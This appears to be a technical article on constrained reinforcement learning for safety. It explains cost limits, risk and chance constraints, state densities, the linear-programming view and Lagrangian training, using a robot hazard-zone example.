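# Constrained reinforcement learning for safety: cost limits, risk measures, state densities and the avoidance of undesirable states

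## What does it mean to constrain a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second requirement, which the designer states separately from the reward. For instance, a designer might reward a robot arm for assembling parts quickly and also require its average number of collisions per shift to stay below a set limit. Constrained reinforcement learning is part of safe reinforcement learning, a wider field whose proposed uses include robots, vehicles, power grids, drug dosing and investment portfolios.

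### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. A transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$, and a reward function assigns a number to that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from start to finish.

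A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. If the policy is random, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training searches for a good policy. In current practice, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

What makes a policy good is its return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often discount this sum: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts only $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Discounting favours early rewards and keeps the sum finite when an episode has no end. Since both the environment and the policy can be random, the quantity to maximise is the expected return,

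$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the same expectation for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ also fixes the first action as $a$. The advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better $a$ is than the average action under $\pi$ in that state.

### The hazard-zone example

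A small example illustrates these quantities. A robot stands at a fork on the way to a goal. It can go around a hazard zone and receive a reward of 1 at the goal, or cross the zone and receive a reward of 2. Inside the zone, it chooses after each step whether to stay or leave for the goal. Each step in the zone costs 1, which the designer records separately from the reward. The episode ends at the goal, and neither reward nor cost is discounted.

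Policy A always enters the zone and leaves after one step. Policy B enters with probability 0.1 and, after each step inside, leaves with probability 0.1, so a stay averages 10 steps. Policy C always takes the bypass.

Policy A has an expected return of 2, and policy C has an expected return of 1. Policy B earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so its expected return is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$. The fork therefore has value 1.1 under B. The zone has value 2 however long the robot has already been inside, because the reward does not depend on the number of steps. An agent that learned from reward alone would learn to enter the zone and would have no reason to leave after one step rather than fifty.

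### Why cost is separate from reward

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each step in the zone. With a penalty of 0.9, a quick crossing is still the best plan, because it earns a net 1.1 and the bypass earns 1. A penalty of 1.1 makes the bypass best. The designer cannot tell from the description of the zone whether the penalty should be above or below 1, and in a realistic task cannot see at what penalty the best plan changes. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) object to weighted sums of reward and cost in general, because someone has to tune the weights and no choice of weights guarantees that the agent will respect the limit.

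It is often easier to set a limit on unsafe behaviour than to choose a reward penalty for it. An engineer knows the torque that damages a joint, and a hospital may have a maximum dose, but neither could say how much task reward to subtract for each violation. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) therefore defend constraints as convenient, using the example of a factory arm that must learn its job without harming people nearby. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) go further in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, arguing that constraints are the best way to capture unsafe behaviour.

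That is probably right where a natural limit exists. Where there is none, separating cost from reward only replaces one judgement, how heavily to weight the cost, with another, where to set the threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) puts the choice of threshold first among the drawbacks of the constrained approach, since a poor choice makes the constraint too permissive or too restrictive. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adds that an over-cautious limit, such as zero, can ruin performance on the task.

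The formal version of the idea is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It is an MDP with one or more cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. A cost function has the same form as a reward function: it attaches a number to each move, typically 1 for an unwanted event and 0 otherwise. Every policy then has an expected total cost alongside its expected return,

$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

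and a policy is allowed if $J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i$ for every $i$. The task is to find the allowed policy with the highest expected return. García and Fernández picture this as cutting a smaller region out of the space of all policies and optimising only inside it. The order matters: no amount of reward can buy a policy its way into the region. If the region is empty the problem has no solution, so theorists normally assume that at least one allowed policy exists.

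Costs are usually non-negative. Achiam and colleagues' definition also permits negative costs, but these could let an agent offset a later violation with earlier good behavior, which designers rarely intend when they set a limit.

### Unsafe states and visit counts

Many designers think first of states the agent should never reach, such as a robot arm in contact with a person, a walking robot fallen on the floor, or a firm in bankruptcy. These states make up the unsafe set. Gu and colleagues list several rival definitions of safety. Under one of them, people label the states by hand, and an agent is safe if it never reaches a state labeled "unsafe".

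States just outside the unsafe set are often dangerous too, because the agent can no longer avoid entering it. A car travelling fast one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no steering or braking will prevent the crash. The feasible set, which control theorists also call the viability kernel, contains only the states from which some policy can avoid the unsafe set forever. The car is therefore outside the feasible set, even though it has not yet entered the unsafe set.

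To speak of how often an agent visits a state, one needs a count. The state density of a policy is the expected number of visits to each state, discounted where the problem is discounted, and the state-action density is the same count for each pair of state and action:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi), \qquad \rho^\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

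At the fork in the hazard-zone example the state density is 1 under all three policies, because each episode passes through it exactly once. The literature also calls the state-action density the occupancy measure. Its use lies in a simple identity. If $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

and the expected cost is the same sum with cost in place of reward. Two policies with the same state-action density therefore have the same expected return and the same expected cost, however differently their individual episodes run.

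Papers differ in how they scale the count. Achiam and colleagues multiply the state density by $1-\gamma$, which makes it a probability distribution over states, and Kushwaha and colleagues do the same for state-action pairs. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the scaled figure is a hundredth of the expected number of visits. Kushwaha and colleagues compare a cost computed from scaled counts with a limit on the unscaled total, which is correct only if the limit is also multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Without discounting, this factor is zero, so only the unscaled count makes sense.

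### Four things a constraint can restrict

One can sort constrained methods into four families by the quantity they restrict. Average-cost constraints limit the expected total cost, as the CMDP does. Risk constraints limit the distribution of cost across episodes, for example through the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the mean cost of a chosen percentage of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. Density constraints limit how often the agent visits particular states. Nearness methods restrict or penalise how close the agent comes to the unsafe set, so they act before a violation happens.

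The categories overlap. If the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the expected cost equals the total density of the unsafe states, so limiting one limits the other. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) still treats that case as a separate formulation, because roboticists often start from a map of forbidden places. The nearness family also includes methods that are not strictly constraints, such as intrinsic fear, a 2017 method that Achiam and colleagues class as a heuristic that motivates an agent to avoid rare catastrophes.

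### On average, or in every episode

Suppose a designer permits an average of one collision per episode. A robot that collides once in every episode meets this limit, but so does one that has no collisions in ninety-nine episodes and a hundred in the next. Whether the second robot is acceptable depends on the consequences of a collision, which the average does not take into account. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers the control of chemical plants, therefore describes the safety guarantees of the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as only statistical.

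Wachi and colleagues set out stricter alternatives next to the average. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode ever enters the unsafe set:

$$\Pr(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \delta.$$

It counts the episodes in which the agent enters the unsafe set, not how long the agent stays there. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the limit with probability one, so the second robot violates it. A limit can also apply at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque on a robot's joint, where one step with excessive torque can break the motor, however low the torque is at other steps.

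*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a limit on average cost can imply a chance constraint if the cost function is suitably chosen, but that the two are not equivalent.

Much of reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the rest of an optimal plan, from any state it reaches, is itself optimal for an agent starting there. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), a short operations research paper, reported that constraints on expected state-action frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates this principle, whereas constraints on each sample path (each individual run) do not have this defect. One explanation is that an expectation averages over all the ways an episode could unfold, so what the agent may do after an unlucky event depends on how carefully it would have behaved if events had gone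 differently.

### During training, or after it

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning in which safety matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". These two requirements are quite different. Safety in deployment can be checked by running the trained policy and measuring its costs. Safety during learning concerns every policy the agent tried, including the bad early ones, and the natural measure is the average cost over the whole of training.

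Avoiding undesirable states is much harder while the agent is still learning. An agent that learns by random exploration has to enter an undesirable state to find out that it is undesirable. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot avoid such states completely without outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice. Their recurring example is a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash by itself and so cannot use a crash to learn what to avoid.

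Many researchers have required an agent to satisfy its constraints only after training, because a crash in simulation does no harm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei observed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents were then trained mostly or entirely in simulation. They expected this to change because simulators would struggle to reproduce things like human behaviour. An agent that trains among people can injure them during training.

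The two distinctions are independent. For example, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues aims to keep every intermediate policy close to its cost limit during training. But the limit is on an average, so a single training episode can exceed it by a wide margin without contradicting their claims.

### A short history

The theory came from operations research, where one controller often has to serve several objectives at once, such as short delays and high throughput in a queue. The standard reference is Altman's book *Constrained Markov decision processes* (1999). *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) had already developed the discounted theory for countable sets of states and defined occupation measures, so Kushwaha and colleagues are not quite right to credit the book with introducing the CMDP. This work could treat the transition probabilities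 as known. For a finite problem with a known model, linear programming finds the optimal policy without trial and error.

García and Fernández's 2015 survey divides safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Constrained criteria are one of four groups of the first kind, which also include worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria. Several of the constrained methods in the survey have no separate cost and instead require the expected return to stay above a minimum, or the variance of the return to stay below a maximum. One constrained method was already in use in a tax collection system at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance, where the constraints were legal rules, business rules and staff resources.

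Constrained reinforcement learning began to spread to deep learning in about 2017, when Achiam and colleagues presented what they called the first general-purpose policy search algorithm guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at each update. They used it to train neural networks with thousands of parameters on simulated walking tasks. In 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main formalism for safe exploration, and released a suite of simulated environments, *Safety Gym*, to measure progress. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the suite that the field had not agreed on the right formalism. In 2024 Wachi and colleagues counted seven common ways of writing the safety constraint, and found little analysis of how they relate to one another.

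## What does a limit on average cost guarantee?

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises its expected return subject to a limit $d$ on its expected total cost. This expectation averages over all the episodes a policy might produce and all the states in which they might start. In most papers, it also discounts later costs. A policy can therefore meet the limit and still do serious harm in a few episodes, from a few starting states, or late in an episode.

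### The problem as a linear programme

The expected return is not a linear function of the action probabilities, because an early action changes which states the agent reaches later. Altman's theory gets round this by treating the state-action densities $\rho(s,a)$ as the unknowns. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these densities, so all that remains is to exclude densities that no policy could produce. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s$, and $c(s,a)$ is the average cost of taking action $a$ there, the problem becomes

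$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\rho \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,\\
& \sum_a \rho(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the flow equation. Its left side is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$, which must equal the episodes that start in $s$ plus the arrivals from other states, with each arrival discounted by one step. The course notes *Linear programming formulation* explain that adding a cost limit to an ordinary MDP adds only one row to the programme.

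Standard software solves such programmes quickly when the numbers of states and actions are moderate. The policy then follows from the densities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

In a state the agent never visits, the denominator is zero and the policy can be anything.

In the hazard-zone example, let $x$ be the probability that the robot enters the zone and $u$ the expected number of times it chooses to stay another step. The robot leaves once for each entry, so it spends $x+u$ steps in the zone on average. Its expected return is $1+x$ and its expected cost is $x+u$. The problem is to maximise $1+x$ subject to $x+u\le d$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Staying adds to the cost but not to the return, so $u=0$ at the optimum. With a limit of $d=1$, the optimum is $x=1$, which is policy A.

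The example has no discounting. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* extends the linear programme to undiscounted costs that accumulate until the process stops, but it assumes that every step has a strictly positive cost. Some steps of the example cost nothing, so the extension does not cover it, but the example is small enough to check by hand.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

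If the designer lowers the limit to 0.5, the best policy is random: it enters the zone with probability one half and leaves after one step. Its expected return is 1.5. The best deterministic policy within the limit is C, with a return of 1, because a robot that always enters the zone has a cost of at least 1. The designer could get the same densities as the random policy by tossing a coin before each episode to choose between A and C.

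Here a single constraint is enough to require a randomised policy, though Kushwaha and colleagues associate such policies with multiple constraints. The number of constraints limits how much randomness an optimal policy needs. The linear programme has one row for each state's flow equation and one for each cost limit, and some optimal solution has no more positive densities than the programme has rows. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive density, so with $M$ cost limits at most $M$ are left for additional actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with countably many states, some optimal stationary policy (one that does not change with time) likewise needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. For limits on long-run average cost, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that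 an agent with $M$ limits never has to randomise in more than $M$ states.

Few people would object to a random choice when the cost is electricity, but when the cost is a risk of injury, the operator has to explain why a random number decided who faced it.

Constrained problems also can't be solved by backward induction, the usual method for MDPs, which starts at the last step and picks the best action for each state in turn. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains this and uses a linear programme instead. In the hazard-zone example with a limit of 0.5, the optimal policy enters the zone in half of all episodes. But a problem that started inside the zone with the same limit would have no solution, because leaving the zone costs at least 1.

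This is the conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality that Haviv complained about in 1996. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) replies that the rest of the plan is still optimal at each state the agent reaches, but for a problem with a modified constraint. Inside the hazard zone, the modified limit would be 1. This preserves the principle, but it means that an agent in a dangerous state may be under a looser limit than the designer's.

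### Averaging over episodes

Policies A and B both have an expected cost of 1, so both meet a limit of 1, and average cost alone cannot distinguish them. Policy A has a cost of exactly 1 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and averages 10 in the rest. Under policy B, the robot spends more than 20 steps in the zone in about one episode in 82. A ranks higher in the linear programme because it earns more reward.

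Trained agents show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25 on the total cost of an episode. On one task, policies from Achiam and colleagues' algorithm had a mean cost of 19, averaged over three training runs of 100 test episodes each. The worst tenth of episodes had a mean cost of 139, so the other nine tenths must have averaged about 6.

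A limit on the mean does restrict single episodes to some extent. Suppose a fraction $p$ of episodes cost $k$ or more. Since no episode costs less than zero, these episodes alone bring the mean to at least $pk$. For the total cost $C$ of an episode, this gives Markov's inequality:

$$\Pr(C\ge k)\le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k}\le\frac{d}{k}.$$

A mean of at most 25 therefore allows a cost of 100 or more in up to a quarter of episodes. The mean alone can't give a better bound, because a policy with a cost of 100 in a quarter of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean of 25. The inequality excludes very little close to the limit. A policy could have a cost of 26 in 25 of every 26 episodes, exceeding 25 about 96 per cent of the time, and still have a mean of 25. Tetteh and Fleming also used walking tasks in which each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the cost and episodes last up to 1,000 steps.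 A robot could exceed the threshold at every step in 25 of every 1,000 episodes and still meet the limit.

The inequality is more useful when the limit $d$ is below 1. If each step in the unsafe set costs 1, an episode that enters the set costs at least 1, so the probability of entering is at most $d$. Wachi and colleagues derive the same bound by adding the probabilities of being in the unsafe set at each step. The bound is exact for policy A, which always enters the zone, but far too high for policy B, where it gives 1 when the true probability is 0.1.

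### Averaging over starting states

The expected cost also averages over where episodes begin:

$$J_C(\pi)=\sum_s \mu(s)\,V_C^\pi(s),$$

where $V_C^\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of an episode that starts in $s$. Imagine a delivery robot that works in ten buildings, each equally often. In nine of them it never bumps into anyone, and in the tenth, a crowded one, it averages ten collisions per episode. Its expected cost is 1, and the people in the tenth building bear all of it.

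For a single starting state $s$, the limit guarantees only that $V_C^\pi(s)\le d/\mu(s)$. If the limit is 25 and episodes start in $s$ 1 per cent of the time, the bound is 2,500. An episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step has a total cost of at most 1,000, so the limit excludes nothing for this start. The average also depends on how often each start occurs. If the operator later sends the robot mostly to the crowded building, the expected cost rises towards 10 although the policy has not changed.

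The same objection applies to what happens after the start. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a robot may satisfy its limit from the initial state and then reach a narrow passage full of people where its expected future cost is far too high. They propose that, after any history the agent could actually have, the expected discounted cost from then on should stay below a threshold for the current state. In the hazard-zone example, a threshold of 1 in every state would allow policy A and rule out policy B, because a robot following B can expect to spend ten steps in the zone once it has entered.

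Gan and Mandal give an example in which the stronger requirement changes the solution. An episode starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and then moves to $s_3$, where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other does nothing. The threshold is 0 at $s_1$ and 1 at the other two states. A policy that depends only on the current state must never take the rewarding action, because it would then also incur a cost in episodes that start in $s_1$. A policy with memory can take that action only when the episode started in $s_2$, which gives an expected return of $\gamma/2$.

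This policy has the same state-action density as one that takes the rewarding action half the time regardless of the start state. For any limit on average cost, therefore, both policies satisfy it or both violate it, even though the second incurs a cost in episodes from $s_1$ that the designer meant to rule out.

The stronger requirement makes it harder to find a good policy without memory. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best one is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. If the policy can use memory, their algorithm computes a nearly optimal one in polynomial time, provided the designer accepts a small violation of each threshold. The requirement still limits only an expectation, so from any given point onwards a policy can satisfy it despite a small chance of disaster, because many safe continuations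 keep the average low.

### What discounting does to late harm

With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 is multiplied by $0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066$. Suppose the limit on total discounted cost is 25, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each violation costs 1. An agent that violates at every step from the start can do so for 28 steps without exceeding the limit, while an agent that commits no violations in the first 138 steps can violate at all of the remaining 862.

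Discounting would make sense if each step had a 1 per cent chance of being the last, but not for a machine that will certainly run for all 1,000 steps. With random endings, few episodes would reach step 500, and the discounted cost would equal the expected cost up to the end of the episode. Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they tested train their value functions on discounted costs, while the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs. A policy can therefore look safe by the measure used in training but exceed the limit in the test.

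A designer can discount costs less than rewards, or not at all. Wachi and colleagues' definition gives the cost its own discount factor, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the cost. When the discount factors differ, the optimal policy may have to change with time. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if at least one policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy becomes deterministic and stationary after a certain step, though it may need to randomise before then.

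For episodes of fixed length, the linear programme still works with a separate density for each time step. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), the flow equation requires the visits to a state at one step to equal the arrivals from the step before. Discount factors appear only as weights in the sums for return and cost, and the weight on cost can be 1 at every step.

### Why a limit of zero is different

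If costs cannot be negative, their average is zero only if the cost is zero with probability one. A limit of exactly zero on the average is therefore an almost-sure constraint, which forbids every violation that has a positive probability. Safe episodes and safe starting states cannot make up for a violation. Discounting does not help either, because a discounted cost of 0.0066 is still greater than zero.

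In the linear programme, a zero limit forces $\rho(s,a)=0$ for every state and action with a positive cost. The designer can get the same effect by deleting those actions, then repeatedly deleting any action that could lead to a state with no actions left. The result is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, for which some deterministic policy is optimal. In the hazard-zone example, that policy is C.

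Any positive limit, however small, lets the robot enter the zone. With a limit of 0.01, it may enter in one episode in a hundred and leave after one step, or enter in one episode in ten thousand and stay for a hundred steps.

A limit of zero can easily rule out every policy. If the robot has even a one-in-a-million chance of sliding into the zone while on the bypass, every policy has a positive expected cost and violates the limit. The formulation then can't rank the policies, even though deliberately avoiding the zone is safer than entering it. The designer therefore has to set a positive limit, which again allows low costs in some cases to offset high costs in others.

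### Budgets and catastrophes

The case for limiting average cost is partly mathematical. The problem stays linear however many limits it has, so a designer who cares about energy, noise and wear can add a limit on each. Wachi and colleagues say the formulation is popular because expected cost has the same structure as expected return. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of reward plus a weighted cost is the value of the reward plus the weighted value of the cost, so algorithms built for reward can also handle cost. Training methods based on Lagrange multipliers rely on this.

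Average cost is also the right quantity to limit for some purposes. Suppose the cost in the hazard-zone example is wear on the wheels, and a company buys wheels for ten thousand episodes. Over those episodes, policy A causes exactly 10,000 units of wear. Policy B also causes 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 424, or 4 per cent. The company has little reason to care which episodes caused the wear, since they all draw on the same stock of wheels.

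A limit on average cost does not suit every budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in a discussion of drones, treats battery reserve as a constraint on the whole mission and collision avoidance as a condition on each state. Battery use does accumulate over a mission, but charge left over from other missions cannot help a drone that runs out of power over water. A limit on average consumption is therefore better suited to controlling the operator's electricity bill than to protecting the reserve.

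*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes constraints in expectation as convenient for learning from noisy samples but "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". This shortcoming is most serious for catastrophes, because a policy can offset them in the average with many safe runs, as *SteinGate* (2026) points out. Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure constraints, which are stricter, usually lower the reward.

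In principle, a designer can answer the criticism about catastrophes by giving collisions their own cost signal, with a cost of 1 for each collision, no discounting, and a limit of one in a million on the expected total per episode. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an episode contains a collision is then at most one in a million. This works if the designer knows the transition probabilities and can compute the expected cost exactly, but an agent that learns by trial and error can only estimate it from samples. If the agent's true collision rate were one in a thousand episodes, a thousand times the limit, a test of 100 episodes would still contain no collisions about nine times out of ten.

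## How is a policy trained to meet a cost limit?

The linear programme requires the transition probabilities, which an agent that learns by trial and error does not know. It also requires listing every state-action pair, and a robot that steers by camera has far too many. Deep reinforcement learning instead improves a neural-network policy in small steps, using costs measured in sample episodes.

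Two main methods bring the limit into those steps. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), developed by Achiam and colleagues, imposes the limit on every policy update.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is a price per unit of cost. It enters the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

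For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so finding the policy with the highest Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r-\lambda c$. Training repeats four steps:

1. Subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward.
2. Improve the policy on this adjusted reward, with any standard algorithm.
3. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost.
4. Raise the multiplier if the estimate exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

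The last step is the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where the step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price reacts.

In the simplest theory, the second step finds the best policy for the current multiplier. Training a policy fully for every multiplier value would take far too long, so most implementations make a few policy updates and then change the multiplier. Convergence proofs for this version require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the agent may therefore go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

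The most common deep-learning version is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a relatively small change to the code.

This approach is more attractive than a fixed penalty because the designer chooses the cost limit and training searches for the penalty weight. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) warns that if a weight set by hand is too large, the policy may be safe only because it never reaches the goal.

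### Zero duality gap

The method can work only if some Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ leads to the best return that the limit allows. For each $\lambda$, the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies, $g(\lambda)$, is at least the best allowed return. This is because the best allowed policy has a cost of at most $d$, so the Lagrangian adds a non-negative term to its return, and other policies may give the Lagrangian a higher value. The lowest value of $g$ over all multipliers is therefore the tightest upper bound they can provide, and the difference between this bound and the best allowed return is the duality gap.

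In the hazard-zone example with a limit of 0.5, when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the best policy enters the zone and leaves after one step, and the Lagrangian is $2-\lambda(1-0.5)=2-0.5\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the bypass is best, and the Lagrangian is $1+0.5\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda=1$, where $g$ has its lowest value, 1.5. This equals the best return allowed under the limit, so the duality gap is zero.

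*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for discounted problems in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because Slater's condition does not guarantee a zero gap without concavity, and the expected return is not a concave function of the policy.

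The proof first shows that the best return is a concave function of the cost limit. Suppose one policy is the best for a limit of 0.2 and another is the best for a limit of 0.8. An equal mixture of their state-action densities is the density of some policy, with an expected cost of at most 0.5 and a return halfway between the two. The best return at 0.5 is therefore at least the average of the best returns at 0.2 and 0.8. The same argument applies to any pair of limits. Given this concavity, a standard theorem implies that the duality gap is zero. In the hazard-zone example, the best return is $1+d$ up to a limit of $d=1$ and stays at 2 afterwards. Below $d=1$, the right Lagrange multiplier is the slope of this function, 1, because each extra unit of permitted cost adds one unit of return.

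Slater's condition requires that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit. If costs cannot be negative, no policy can meet this condition when the limit is zero, so the theorem does not cover that case, which is of practical interest.

The theorem also allows any policy, including ones that no neural network represents. If a network can match every policy to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, Paternain and colleagues show that the error from using it is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use cannot match every policy this closely, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a single bell curve over steering angles cannot give high probability both to passing an obstacle on the left and to passing it on the right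 without also giving high probability to hitting it.

Their proof that training converges adds a third assumption, that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for every value of the Lagrange multiplier. They show why this matters with a robot on a grid that can reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they computed the best path exactly for each multiplier value, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took only one policy-gradient step per value, the gap shrank more slowly, though the robot still learned to take the safe bridge. When they forced the policy to treat large blocks of cells alike, the robot could not learn the task at all.

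The same approach extends to chance constraints. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* replaces a limit $\delta$ on the probability of ever leaving the safe states with a limit on the expected number of steps outside them, which the Lagrangian method can handle. The new limit is stricter, so it may rule out every policy. To ensure that at least one policy meets it, the paper assumes there is a policy whose probability of leaving the safe states is at most $\delta$ divided by the number of steps in an episode. If $\delta$ is 1 per cent and episodes last 1,000 steps, that policy may leave the safe states in only one episode in 100,000.

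### Why training oscillates

When the duality gap is zero, solving the dual problem gives the best return within the cost limit but doesn't identify the policy that achieves it. In the hazard-zone example with a limit of 0.5, the robot should enter the zone half the time. But with a Lagrange multiplier of 1, a quick crossing and the bypass earn the same adjusted reward, so every entry probability from 0 to 1 is equally good, including always entering, which incurs twice the allowed cost. With any other multiplier, the robot should either always enter or never enter, so no fixed multiplier makes entering half the time the only optimal policy.

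Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.05, the step size is 0.2, and the agent finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier. For the first ten rounds the robot always enters, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.5, and the multiplier rises by 0.1 per round. In the eleventh round the multiplier is 1.05 and the robot takes the bypass. Its cost is then 0.5 below the limit, so the multiplier falls to 0.95 and the robot enters again. The two policies keep alternating. The average cost over a cycle is 0.5 and the average return is 1.5, which are both correct, but no single round produces the right policy.

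Real training changes the policy gradually, which replaces the jumps with waves. Let $x$ be the entry probability, and let the robot always leave after one step. The Lagrangian is $1+x-\lambda(x-0.5)$, so a small gradient step raises $x$ when the price is below 1 and lowers it when the price is above 1. In continuous time, with $\alpha$ for the speed of the multiplier,

$$\dot x = 1-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha\,(x-0.5).$$

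These are the equations of a frictionless pendulum making small swings. The pair $(x,\lambda)$ circles the solution $(0.5,\,1)$ and never gets closer. The multiplier $\lambda$ is only passing 1 when the cost peaks, and it reaches its own peak when the cost has fallen back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier when they trained neural networks.

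One response is to use the averaged policy, which means keeping every policy from training and picking one at random before each episode. This gives the right expected cost but requires storing thousands of networks. Averaging their parameters instead does not work, because the resulting network need not behave like an average of the originals. If only the final policy is deployed, its expected cost depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

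Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ties are widespread. The best constrained policy must also be optimal for the adjusted reward when the Lagrange multipliers are set correctly. If that policy has to randomise, it ties with a deterministic one, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. With the correct multipliers, every policy earns the same adjusted reward, so knowing the multipliers doesn't help find the best policy.

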